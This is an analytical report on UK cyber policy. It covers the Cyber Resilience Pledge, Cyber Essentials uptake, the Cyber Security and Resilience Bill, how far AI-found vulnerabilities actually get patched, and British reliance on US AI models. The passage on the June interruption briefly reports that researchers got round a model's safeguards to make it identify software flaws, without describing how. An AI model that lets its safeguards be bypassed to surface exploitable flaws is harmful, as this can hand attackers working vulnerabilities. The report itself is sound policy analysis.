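Harrods, Tesco and the outsourcing company Serco joined within two weeks, according to the change log of the official list of signatories, the UK government's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* (2026). Officials reported adding 68 names between the launch and 21 August, including the hotel company Whitbread and the oil and gas producer Harbour Energy. Judging by their names, most of the rest sell IT or security services, and many are very small. These firms may well be sincere, but they stand to gain if large companies start demanding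 certificates from thousands of suppliers. The Record made the same observation about the security consultancies that signed at the launch.

The official count passed 140 by mid-September, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). The latest figure, from 3 November, is over 230, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). (DCMS, the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, took over DSIT's cyber security team in July.) Recruitment sped up, from about 70 organisations in the ten weeks after the launch to roughly 90 in the seven weeks before the November announcement. The total is still small next to the 13,000 organisations that were using Early Warning by October 2025, before the pledge existed (Burges Salmon, *Security minister urges UK businesses to strengthen cyber resilience*).

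### What Cyber Essentials requires

The scheme has five technical controls, which the UK government compares to locking the doors and windows. A company must put firewalls between its network and the internet. It must configure its devices securely, which includes changing default passwords and removing unused software. It must also install updates for serious security flaws within 14 days, limit what each user account can do, and protect its machines against malware.

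At the basic level, a company fills in a questionnaire and an outside assessor marks the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same controls, but the assessor also tests the company's systems. Certificates last a year.

DSIT reported that a record 61,430 certificates were issued in the year to 30 June 2026, of which 46,245 were basic and 15,185 were Plus. Since a company has to pass the basic level before it can get Plus, many Plus holders are probably counted twice, and the number of certified organisations is likely to be nearer 46,000. Britain has over five million businesses, so fewer than one in a hundred hold a certificate. Many of the five million are people working alone, for whom a certificate may be pointless. Even so, uptake is low for a scheme the government has promoted since 2014.

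Price was one obstacle for small firms. In November DCMS announced a 75% discount for small and medium-sized businesses, which cuts the price to between £80 and £125 plus VAT. Signatories of the pledge can also refer groups of small suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers will get a free adviser. This gives large companies a more solid reason to sign than a place on an official list.

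### Does certification work?

In the October 2025 letter, ministers told companies that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance. Pat McFadden, then a Cabinet Office minister, had used the same figure in a foreword to the NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024). Ministers did not name the insurers, give the number of policies or explain which companies they had compared on either occasion.

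Selection could account for a good part of the gap. Companies that get certified are probably more careful to begin with and would have fewer breaches anyway. Free insurance may also bias the comparison. Businesses with a turnover under £20 million get free cyber insurance when they certify their whole organisation. If the 92% figure includes these policies, the certified group contains many small firms that never sought insurance, have little for criminals to extort, and may have forgotten they are covered. The uncertified policyholders all chose to buy insurance, perhaps because they felt at risk.

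Selection could explain the whole difference only if uncertified companies were twelve and a half times as likely to claim even when the controls did nothing. Carefulness alone is very unlikely to produce that ratio, but it might if combined with a large difference in size. Nobody outside the insurers can tell without the underlying data.

Companies that had no choice about getting certified would provide a better test. According to the UK government's information pack, some organisations that made the certificate compulsory for third parties saw "up to an 80% reduction in incidents". The pack links to an account of St James's Place, a wealth management company that required Cyber Essentials Plus across its network of partner firms. Such cases are more relevant to the pledge, since most newly certified suppliers will be following a customer's orders. But the 80% figure is the best result,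 incidents may have fallen for other reasons, and the Plus level includes a hands-on test that the pledge does not require.

The controls almost certainly help, because they close the holes that ordinary criminals use. But a supplier that fills in the questionnaire only to keep a customer should expect a benefit well short of 92%.

### The case for public promises

Supporters can point out that the pledge already exists. Ministers published the text in April, and the first companies were due to register for Early Warning by August. The Bill took more than four years to reach Parliament. For a company facing attackers who have just acquired much better tools, a modest improvement this year may be worth more than a thorough one in 2028.

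The pledge can also reach companies that the law leaves out, because any company, of any size, can sign it. Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover suffered two of the most expensive attacks of 2025, but retailers and carmakers are not the Bill's main focus. IT Pro's *UK’s Cyber Resilience Pledge gathers momentum as 60 firms sign up* reported that Kendall called the pledge's actions "practical, achievable and proven to make a difference". In the same article, Julian David, the chief executive of techUK, argued that security must be a responsibility of a company's leaders rather than an IT matter, given that attacks cost the economy an estimated £14.7 billion a year.

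The pledge could do the most good in supply chains. A small manufacturer may ignore a letter from a minister, but it will probably listen to a customer that buys half its output. If each of the 230 signatories got 100 uncertified suppliers to obtain a certificate, the number of certified organisations would rise by 23,000, or about half. Supply chains overlap, so the real increase would be smaller, and nobody knows whether 100 is realistic. Still, a few hundred large buyers could easily achieve more in two years than the government's publicity has in twelve. The government already demands a certificate from most of its own suppliers.

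Publicity may also push companies to keep their promises. If a company suffers a breach after its chief executive has signed a public declaration, the chief executive will have to explain to journalists and shareholders whether the promised audit was done. This pressure works only on companies that care about their reputation, but those are often the ones with the largest supply chains.

### Who will not sign

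Critics reply that a voluntary scheme attracts the companies that need it least. A firm with old systems, no security staff and an indifferent board has good reason not to sign, because it would be promising work it does not want to do. The list of signatories fits this worry fairly well, since it includes many security consultancies and large companies that recently suffered costly cyberattacks. Horne complained in the NCSC's 2024 review that not enough organisations were following its guidance, and the pledge is largely a promise to follow that same guidance.

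Jamie MacColl, a researcher at RUSI, told The Record that the number of signatories was low. He said he would be surprised if most FTSE 350 companies did not already meet an equivalent standard, and asked why they would go through Cyber Essentials when many hold certificates with far more controls. The low turnout may therefore be a poor measure of how secure these companies are. However, the pledge is a commitment to look at suppliers, which even a company with excellent defences may never have done. It does not require signatories to get Cyber Essentials.

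The critics are probably right that the pledge will do little for the signatories' own networks. A well-run company has already done most of what it requires, and a badly run one can sign, register for two services and do nothing more. The supporters have a better argument about suppliers, because some of the firms most at risk will not sign but will still have to get a certificate when a customer insists.

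If that is happening, the number of certificates should grow clearly faster than it did before the launch, when the rolling annual total rose by 2,340 in the three months to 30 June 2026. The November discount will make the pledge's effect harder to isolate, because cutting the price by three quarters would probably increase the number of certificates anyway.

### A step towards regulation

Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security at Ulster University, sees the pledge mainly as a step towards regulation. He told SecurityWeek that governments use voluntary pledges to establish norms "that regulation later formalizes", and described this one as "the soft edge of a hardening policy position". He thinks board accountability and supplier checks will move from good practice to expected practice and eventually become compulsory, so a company that signs now is preparing for rules it will face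 anyway.

MacColl expects a similar outcome for a different reason. He said British cyber policy tends to go from consultation and research to a code of practice, then a voluntary pledge, then regulation. If too few companies sign, ministers can argue that they tried persuasion first. RUSI's *UK cyber pledge draws only a handful of top firms* (2026) quotes him as saying that the private sector has been given "enough rope to hang itself with".

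Curran expects the pledge to lead to regulation by making these practices normal, while MacColl suggests regulation may come because the pledge fails to do so. Both could be right that regulation is coming, but this is hard to test by counting signatures, because regulation could follow whether the pledge succeeds or fails. The government has announced no plan to turn the pledge's actions into law, and has said only that it may revise them at the end of a twelve-month cycle.

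### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Bill updates the NIS Regulations of 2018, the existing cyber security rules for essential services. It is meant to protect services such as energy, water, health care and data centres, according to the UK government's *Government steps up action to strengthen cyber defences*. It also covers managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT systems, and certain digital service providers. There is good reason to include managed service providers, because an intruder who breaks into one may get access to hundreds of its customers at once.

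Secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an Act, will set the detailed security requirements. The government intends these to match the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a much more demanding standard than Cyber Essentials. The pledge does not replace these requirements, and the government says it did not design the pledge specifically for organisations that the Bill covers.

The reporting duties are clearer. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that an organisation would have to notify its regulator within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The NCSC would receive both. Managed service providers, data centre operators and digital service providers would also have to notify customers the incident had probably harmed, and keep them informed.

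Organisations would have to report some significant incidents even when nothing had stopped working, and the pledge contains no similar requirement. At present, a water company that discovers an intruder in its network may have no duty to tell anyone if the intruder hasn't disrupted anything. Such a report could be very valuable to the NCSC, which might then look for the same intruder elsewhere.

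The Bill has progressed slowly. Martin (2026), in *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again*, reported that officials had finished its core provisions in 2022 under Rishi Sunak, whose government never introduced the Bill. Keir Starmer's government delayed it again in September 2025 during a cabinet reshuffle. In August 2026 ministers were still considering adding measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*.

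On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reported that the details will come later, through secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. Peers also debated whether executives should be personally liable under the Bill, according to the headline of SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Personal liability would go much further than the board responsibility in the pledge.

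By early December the Bill was near the end of its passage. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Once both Houses agree on the text, the Bill can receive royal assent and become an Act. Enforcement will probably not begin until 2028, a decade after the regulations it updates. By then, a company that signed the pledge in July 2026 should have published its first annual update, and perhaps its second.

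The pledge and the Bill are therefore only partly alternatives. A power company will have legal duties whether or not it signs the pledge. The choice between promises and law remains open for the rest of the economy, where the pledge is the main thing the government has to offer. A proposed set of ransomware measures would partly change that. Ministers expect to include them in a National Security Bill next year, Martin reported. As originally drawn up, the measures included compulsory reporting for every victim, whatever its business.

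### Who should pay for a breach

In the October Budget the government also promised to consult in 2027 on "where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin said this could matter more to the technology industry than the new spending on AI security. When criminals break into a company's systems through a flaw in software it bought, the company usually bears most of the cost, because software licences tend to limit what the maker has to pay.

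The economic argument for moving some of that cost to the maker is strong. The maker can fix a flaw once, before selling the product. After the sale, thousands of customers each have to install a patch, and some never will. A maker that had to pay for part of the damage would spend more on finding flaws before release, which would leave fewer for Cyber Shield's agents to find and fix. The pledge instead puts most of the work on buyers and their suppliers.

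Liability would be difficult to design, though. Many breaches involve both a flaw in the software and a customer who ignored the patch for months, and a court would have to divide the blame. Volunteers maintain a lot of the code inside commercial products, and they might give up if they could be sued. Large software companies could insure themselves and raise prices, while small ones might leave the market. The government has promised only to ask whether software companies should pay.

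Software is nonetheless a good test of the pattern MacColl described. The government already has a voluntary Software Security Code of Practice, and in November DCMS announced that 14 more organisations, including Thales and Fortinet, had agreed to promote it as "ambassadors". A week earlier, the government had promised in the Budget to consult on liability. If the consultation leads to legislation, the government will have introduced a voluntary code, recruited organisations to promote it and then legislated, and companies that have ignored the Cyber Resilience Pledge will have reason to expect the same.

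## The case for fixing known weaknesses first

The Cyber Resilience Pledge asks companies to take ordinary precautions. Many people who test and defend networks for a living think those precautions would prevent more breaches than Cyber Shield. In their experience, intruders mostly get in through a weak password, an account with more access than it needs, a badly configured server or a machine too old to update. A national system of AI agents would leave many of these weaknesses in place.

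### What practitioners find

Michael Jepson, who runs penetration testing at the security company CybaVerse, made the argument most fully when Computer Weekly gathered reactions to the NCSC's July outline. Clients pay his team to break into their systems. He said testers commonly find weak passwords, misconfigured systems and poor enforcement of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), though people instinctively blame outdated software. Many organisations also have little idea what is happening on their own networks. In his view, most organisations suffering breaches today are "failing to get the basics right" rather than falling victim to sophisticated AI-driven attacks.

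Michael Adjei, a director of systems engineering at Illumio, doubted that the agents would be as fast as the NCSC hopes. Most of the organisations the country depends on have old equipment and slow patching schedules, so he expects that defence "won't operate at true machine speed in practice". He also worried that agents could amplify existing weaknesses. For example, an agent that trusts a company's staff directory will also trust the account of somebody who left two years ago. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on a scanner's findings and how organisations would use the staff time that agents save.

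All three work for security companies. CybaVerse sells security testing, Illumio sells software that divides a network into compartments to limit how far an intruder can get, and Immersive sells training. Their employers would benefit if the government spent more on the basics, but they might also win work from Cyber Shield, which the NCSC wants to build with security companies. So commercial interest doesn't explain much of their caution.

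The head of the NCSC also agrees with much of this case. In a June lecture, summarised in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, Horne said "far too many significant incidents" were still possible because the fundamentals "are not in place". The NCSC handled more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and linked about three quarters of them to states. Horne did not say how many began with a basic failure, but his remarks suggest that even government hackers often don't need sophisticated methods. In November the agency blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving longstanding weaknesses that AI could uncover and exploit, according to the summary of NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

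Jepson said that much of what compromises organisations is a failure of process or configuration rather than a technical flaw that an AI agent would flag. He is right about process, since a network scan won't reveal that the help desk resets passwords without checking who is calling. But he overstated the point about configuration, which an agent is well suited to checking. With access to the internal network, it could quickly list the administrator accounts without a second login check, the folders open to the internet and the devices that still have their factory password. That is much easier than finding a flaw in code that experts have missed for twenty years, and existing software already does some of it.

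Acting on the list is harder. A hospital that wants to add a second login check for 4,000 nurses on shared ward computers has to choose a method that works with gloves on, buy the equipment, train everyone and decide what happens when a nurse forgets a card on a night shift. An agent can find the missing check in a minute, but it can do very little of the work needed to add it.

### What the Breaches Survey can settle

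The best-known official evidence is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which the research company Ipsos questioned businesses and charities between August and December 2025. In the previous twelve months, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack. Phishing, deceptive messages meant to get people to click a link or hand over a password, affected 38% of businesses, far more than any other type of attack. Of the businesses that noticed any attack, 51% had experienced only phishing. Ransomware affected 1% of businesses, down from 3% a year earlier.

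Most of the attacks targeted people rather than obscure flaws in code, which seems to support the practitioners, but the figures describe types of attack, not causes. A business that received a fraudulent email may count as attacked even if nobody clicked on it. The typical business put the cost of its most disruptive incident at £0, and only about one in twenty put it at £4,000 or more. The survey therefore mostly records nuisances, whereas ministers want Cyber Shield to prevent disasters. It also covers businesses of all sizes, most of them tiny, so the headline percentages are a poor guide to attacks on power companies.

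The survey is probably biased towards simple attacks as well, because businesses can report only what they notice. Almost anyone can recognise a clumsy email from a fake bank, but an intruder who used an unknown flaw and went unnoticed would not appear in the results. The interviews also ended about four months before Anthropic announced Mythos.

The survey is more useful on ordinary defences, because those answers don't depend on spotting an intruder. Only 47% of businesses had two-factor authentication, the most common form of multi-factor authentication, and only 30% monitored what users did on their systems. Just 24% reported having controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers. These figures fit what Jepson's team finds. Businesses may overstate their own security, in which case the real figures are lower.

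### Marks & Spencer and Jaguar Land Rover

Archie Norman, the chairman of Marks & Spencer, told a committee of MPs in July 2025 that the company's attackers had got in by impersonating somebody, using that person's details, and that their route in had partly involved a third party. If so, patching software faster would not have kept them out, but a stricter rule for proving identity might have, and the company could have introduced one without any AI.

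Cyber Shield might still have helped after the attackers got in. Ransomware criminals usually have to explore the network and gain more powerful accounts before they can lock up a company's data. A blue agent that detected unusual activity on an employee's account could have cut off that account's access. The case therefore favours the practitioners on prevention, but leaves some room for the government's argument about rapid containment.

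The attack on Jaguar Land Rover is much less informative. The carmaker stopped production for weeks in September 2025 and did not explain publicly at the time how the attackers had got in. The attack is evidence of how much a breach can cost, which supports Jarvis's point about national security. Without an established cause, though, it is no help in choosing between AI agents and better passwords.

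### PHP2Shell

An emergency in October 2026 was a more recent test of both positions. AP's *Websites struggle after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026) reports that about 70% of the world's websites depend on the programming language PHP. AI agents helped find two critical flaws in PHP, which became known as PHP2Shell, in work that OpenAI said it had led. James Sullivan, who directs cyber research at RUSI, explained that the flaws could in theory let an attacker control a web server without a password.

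PHP's developers released urgent fixes on 21 October for flaws that had been in the software for years (AsiaOne, *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble*, 2026). The FBI advised anyone who could not update at once to take their website offline. The British government ordered dozens of official sites offline (McElroy, *UK orders dozens of official websites offline after flaw warnings*, 2026), and Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that this was to protect data. Downing Street said that no large public-facing critical services were affected.

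Good cyber hygiene would not have removed these flaws. A council that had installed every available patch by 20 October was still running vulnerable code, because the fix did not exist until the next day. This supports the government's case, since only someone looking for unknown flaws could have found them, and criminals or hostile states might have found them first. Sullivan called it "staggering" that some were more than a decade old.

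The disruption to each organisation depended heavily on basic preparation. Those that knew which of their servers used PHP and could update them quickly faced a difficult evening, while those that did not know had to search for the servers or shut systems down. The problem was potentially large. *Code at the centre of cyber alert seen on more than 40%* (McGauran, 2026) reported that PHP was visible on more than 40% of the UK council websites surveyed. The figure measures PHP use, and some of those councils may have installed the fix within hours.

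Sullivan considered it "good practice" to take a website offline while fixing it, and for a page listing bin collections this causes little disruption. A hospital can't take its patient records offline in the same way. An agent that could block only the dangerous kind of request and leave everything else running would be much more valuable there.

In the same week Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave the BBC another example: AI tools had found 500 previously unknown flaws in some public-sector systems. *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor's £600m+ package* (Stan, 2026) repeated the figure without saying how many of the flaws were serious, how many systems the tools had examined, or how many flaws had since been repaired. Without those details, it is unclear how significant the finding is. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, concluded that "we need to padlock our systems",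 which either side of the debate could accept.

### Whether finding flaws leads to fixing them

The practitioners' argument would be much weaker if finding flaws faster reliably led to fixing them faster. The most detailed public data come from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected partners access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and reports flaws to the maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. It publishes a running record of these reports, called the ledger.

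Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, analysed the ledger as it stood on 2 November, when Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 findings. He counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that the total had grown by 11,813 since 8 September, while the number marked as fixed had grown by 15.

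Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a repair rate of only 0.57%, but this isn't a fair measure because most of the findings were unchecked candidates that Anthropic had not sent to anybody, including the maintainers who would have to fix them. The figure of 217 is also too low. Anthropic (2026) says maintainers have patched 629 reported flaws. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that this number includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only the entries with the status "fixed". VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, so it has some interest in being the firm that checks Anthropic's figures.

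Anthropic's own numbers for 2 November show where the findings get stuck.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by AI models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages are not strictly sequential, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside review. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. That share will probably rise, since Anthropic added more than half of the ledger's entries after early September, leaving many maintainers only a few weeks to fix them. The figures also exclude repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products, as Cornelißen points out.

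The first bottleneck is at Anthropic, which said in October that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". Only about a sixth of the candidates had gone through outside review. The company has also confirmed many bugs that it has not yet had the capacity to report. It responded by letting maintainers ask for unchecked findings, which moves the checking to people who already had too much to do.

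Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 that had been assessed or were awaiting assessment, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were low severity and nine were undecided. None of the 25 with a verdict was serious, though curl is only one project and others may have received better reports. Somebody still had to read all 25. Since late October, the curl project has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only in public, because it was getting so many from all sources.

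Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI search for flaws and says that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. He attributes this to checking each finding and supplying a proof before reporting it. The figure is weak evidence because it is self-reported and comes from a tiny project, but his explanation is plausible, because a maintainer who can reproduce a problem in five minutes is more likely to fix it.

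### When the finder owns the code

Microsoft's experience is almost the reverse. On 13 October it released fixes for more than 1,400 flaws (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*), compared with 1,261 in all of 2020, its previous record year. It fixed another 1,093 in November, which took the year's total above 5,100 (Krebs, 2026, *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities*). A year earlier it had averaged about 100 a month. Microsoft credits AI with helping both to find the flaws and to fix them.

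Anthropic similarly says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). An "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability, so the 18,000 shouldn't be compared directly with the 629. But both companies could act on what they found because they own the code and pay engineers to change it, and they don't have to persuade unpaid outsiders to read a report.

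So faster discovery can lead to much faster repair, at least when the same organisation does both. The operators that Cyber Shield is supposed to protect can repair only some of their weaknesses themselves. A water company controls its passwords, settings and firewall rules, and its agents could fix those straight away, but it has to wait for the developers of Windows or PHP to fix flaws in that software.

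Customers still have to install a patch after the maker has produced it. The October fixes put extra strain on security teams, which often test updates first. Microsoft bundles its fixes, so customers don't have to install 1,400 separate patches, but a bundle that changes so much code at once gives a nervous operator more reasons to hesitate. Cyber Essentials allows 14 days to patch serious flaws, but Moody's, the credit-rating agency, found that flaws attackers were already exploiting typically took three months, according to a headline in Infosecurity Magazine.

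Slow patching does a lot of damage. Anthropic, which has good reason to stress the danger of unknown flaws, wrote in June that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but patched on only some devices. If that is right, a programme that helped hospitals and power companies install existing patches in one week instead of twelve could do more good than one that found thousands of new flaws.

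### A backlog of 8,400

Suppose a group of hospitals finds 1,000 flaws a month in its systems and fixes 300. The backlog grows by 700 a month, so after a year 8,400 of these flaws are still unfixed.

If AI doubles only the rate of discovery, the backlog after a year is 20,400 flaws. If it doubles only the rate of repair, the backlog is 4,800. If it doubles both, the backlog is 16,800, twice the original figure, because the gap between the two rates also doubles. At the original rate of discovery, the hospitals would have to repair 1,000 flaws a month to stop the backlog from growing.

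But the size of the backlog is a poor measure of danger. The flaws were there before anybody found them, and attackers will never use most of them. Suppose attackers would exploit 2% of the flaws. The hospitals then find 20 dangerous flaws a month, or 240 a year. If they repair flaws in no particular order, they fix 30% of all flaws, including about 72 of the dangerous ones.

Now suppose they have a reasonably good triage method, which puts 90% of the dangerous flaws at the front of the queue and leaves the other 10% at the back, where nobody gets to them.

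| | Backlog after a year | Dangerous flaws fixed without triage | Dangerous flaws fixed with triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 found, 300 fixed a month | 8,400 | 72 of 240 | 216 of 240 |
| Discovery doubles | 20,400 | 72 of 480 | 432 of 480 |
| Repair doubles | 4,800 | 144 of 240 | 216 of 240 |
| Both double | 16,800 | 144 of 480 | 432 of 480 |

Without triage, doubling the rate of discovery means the hospitals know about twice as many dangerous flaws but still fix only 72. With triage, the same increase doubles the number of dangerous flaws they fix, even though it produces the largest backlog in the table. The hospitals also fix more dangerous flaws with triage at the original rates of discovery and repair than they do by doubling repairs without triage.

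The 2% figure is invented, but it is higher than the share for Microsoft. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra told Krebs that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared so far this year on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, when Microsoft had fixed over 4,000. He advised security teams to patch those 26 first. This is sensible, but a flaw gets onto the list only after someone has used it in an attack, so relying on the list alone would not protect a hospital that was among the first victims.

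Triage is also not enough when too many flaws are dangerous. AI may make it easier to exploit flaws that attackers used to ignore, or to combine several minor ones into a serious attack. In the example, 300 repairs a month are enough until about a third of the flaws are dangerous. Beyond that point, even a team that ranks flaws well falls behind, and only faster repair can help. The table also leaves out time. A dangerous flaw that the hospitals fix in the eleventh month counts as a success, although an attacker could have used it for the previous ten.

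A useful ranking depends on facts about the particular network. Engineers need to know whether an attacker can reach the machine from the internet, whether the attack needs a password, whether working attack code exists and what the machine does. A flaw in the system that controls oxygen supply matters more than the same flaw in the system that displays the canteen menu. So far, AI models have not been very good at separating urgent flaws from lesser ones. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers put the share at 51.3%. Hospitals that received 915 urgent warnings a month and could fix only 300 flaws would still be choosing almost at random.

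A national system might do better because the NCSC knows what attackers are using against other organisations, and sometimes what they plan to use. Telling the hospitals which 20 of this month's 1,000 flaws to worry about would save them more trouble than another scanner would. The practitioners' complaint about ignored findings is therefore a good argument for a Cyber Shield.

### Whether the basics can come first

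Pete Luban of AttackIQ agreed with Jepson that preventable weaknesses give attackers room to operate, but he told Computer Weekly that security teams "cannot wait until AI-driven attacks are fully mature to start adapting". AttackIQ sells software that tests defences by simulating attacks, and Luban expected Cyber Shield to bring faster testing, among other benefits. Even so, his point about timing is a good one. The government has promoted Cyber Essentials since 2014, and three quarters of businesses still don't report having controls in all five of its areas, so work on AI defence may never start if it has to wait until they do.

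The time available for repair is also shrinking. Companies that find a flaw in someone else's software usually keep it private for a while so that the maker can fix it. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027 Anthropic would cut this period from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest. Anthropic's reasons were that AI can now help write the fixes, and that different models increasingly find the same bugs, so a flaw no longer stays secret for months.

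Anthropic made an exception for software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure, where it will agree a longer timetable with the maker. But others could still find the flaw during that time. The operator may be exposed for weeks with no patch to install, and the best it can do in the meantime is restrict the affected machine. Good staff can do this by hand for one flaw but not for thirty in a week, which an agent might manage.

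The government can also reply that repair is part of the design, so it is unfair to judge the programme as only a large scanner. In the long run, this answers Marriott's question about what happens to the findings, but it doesn't at first, because the NCSC plans to start with discovery and automate repair later. During that first stage, the hospitals in the example would have twice as many findings and the same number of engineers, as in the second row of the table.

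The order matters mainly because of those engineers. The government is paying for both AI research and help with the basics, but a hospital trust with four security staff has less choice. If they spend their mornings reading an agent's findings, they have less time for the nurses' new login system. The trust would be worse off if the findings were like those curl received, but it would benefit if each one came with a proof, a sensible ranking and a fix ready to test.

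The programme could avoid much of this conflict by having the agents look for known weaknesses before they search for new flaws in old code. Known weaknesses include forgotten accounts, factory passwords, missing login checks and patches that have been available for months but not installed. The operator can fix most of these without waiting for a manufacturer. Practitioners would get much of what they want, and the NCSC would learn how well its agents perform on problems whose answers engineers can easily check.

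## The case for British control of the technology

Cyber Shield's agents will need an AI model to run on, and American companies make the most capable ones. Jarvis addressed his April appeal to "leading AI companies and UK innovators", according to the UK Government. But ministers want the system to protect hospitals and power stations in a crisis, when losing a supplier would do the most harm. By October ministers were voicing this concern, and Stan quoted one saying of the new Budget money, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

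In the six months between the appeal and that remark, decisions in Washington had twice interrupted British access to leading models.

### The interruptions of June and September

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The suspension frustrated customers across the cyber and technology industries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). *Cut off from the world's most powerful AI, Britain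 leans on Trump* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Downing Street lobbied for a British exemption.

The US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Access resumed on 1 July, 19 days after it stopped. By Anthropic's account, the cause was fairly minor. Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify some software flaws, and Anthropic says several less capable models could identify the same ones.

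In the second interruption, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI the chance to test it first, which had not happened before with an Anthropic model. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (ITPro), drawing on the Financial Times, presented this as the company's choice. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relayed a Telegraph report that the White House had told American companies to stop sharing their latest models with British officials. Both accounts may be right, since a company can choose to withhold a model because its government told it to. The White House had reversed the decision by 11 October, after lobbying by Narayan, and *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models.

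According to Butcher, the restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its American ownership seems to have mattered more than where its researchers work.

Britain has some leverage in these disputes. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that shutting out allies and their safety institutes weakens the evidence that the United States itself would need in a crisis. AISI's test results have some value to Washington, which may help explain why it changed its position.

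### Four meanings of "sovereign"

The law firm Pinsent Masons defines technology sovereignty strictly, as infrastructure "entirely operated, located and governed within one jurisdiction". A system that uses an American company's model over the internet could not meet this definition. In a Commons debate in March, the Liberal Democrat MP Martin Wrigley proposed a more practical test of whether a foreign power could switch the technology off (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 10th March 2026*, 2026).

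In arguments about Cyber Shield, "sovereign" could refer to four kinds of control, and they would have fared very differently on 12 June.

| What Britain controls | Effect of a cut-off like the one in June |
|---|---|
| Ownership of the company that supplies the system | The system stops if the British company rents an American model |
| The data, including where they are and who can read them | The data stay safe, but the system stops |
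| The ability to switch supplier | The system continues on another model, unless the same order covers that one too |
| The model itself | The system continues, as well as that model allows |

Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting similarly said in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* that a business with domestic hosting and software that can move between models still depends on foreign companies if those companies control the most capable models. Magimay called this "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

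On 7 July the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government to say which kind of control it wants and to produce a realistic plan for critical areas. The committee did not ask for every part of the technology to be British. Its chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, warned that Britain could otherwise find its access "cut off at the whim of its partners", according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence*. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* reports that Oxford researchers told parliamentarians on 6 July that the country hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it to depend on when it matters most.

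### Tuncdogan's argument

*AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a RUSI commentary by guest contributor Aybars Tuncdogan, starts from the premise that defenders have to use tools like Mythos, which was then new. An early version of Mythos reportedly helped to find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, and human experts can't work at that rate. Tuncdogan compares the new models to the automated hacking tools that spread in the 2000s. Attackers and competent defenders both adopted those tools, and anyone who went without them fell below the new minimum standard.

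Most organisations can buy the tools, but Tuncdogan thinks it would be dangerous for government, defence and critical infrastructure to rely heavily on a few outside companies. A supplier can raise its prices or change its safety rules, and its government can impose export controls, as happened within months.

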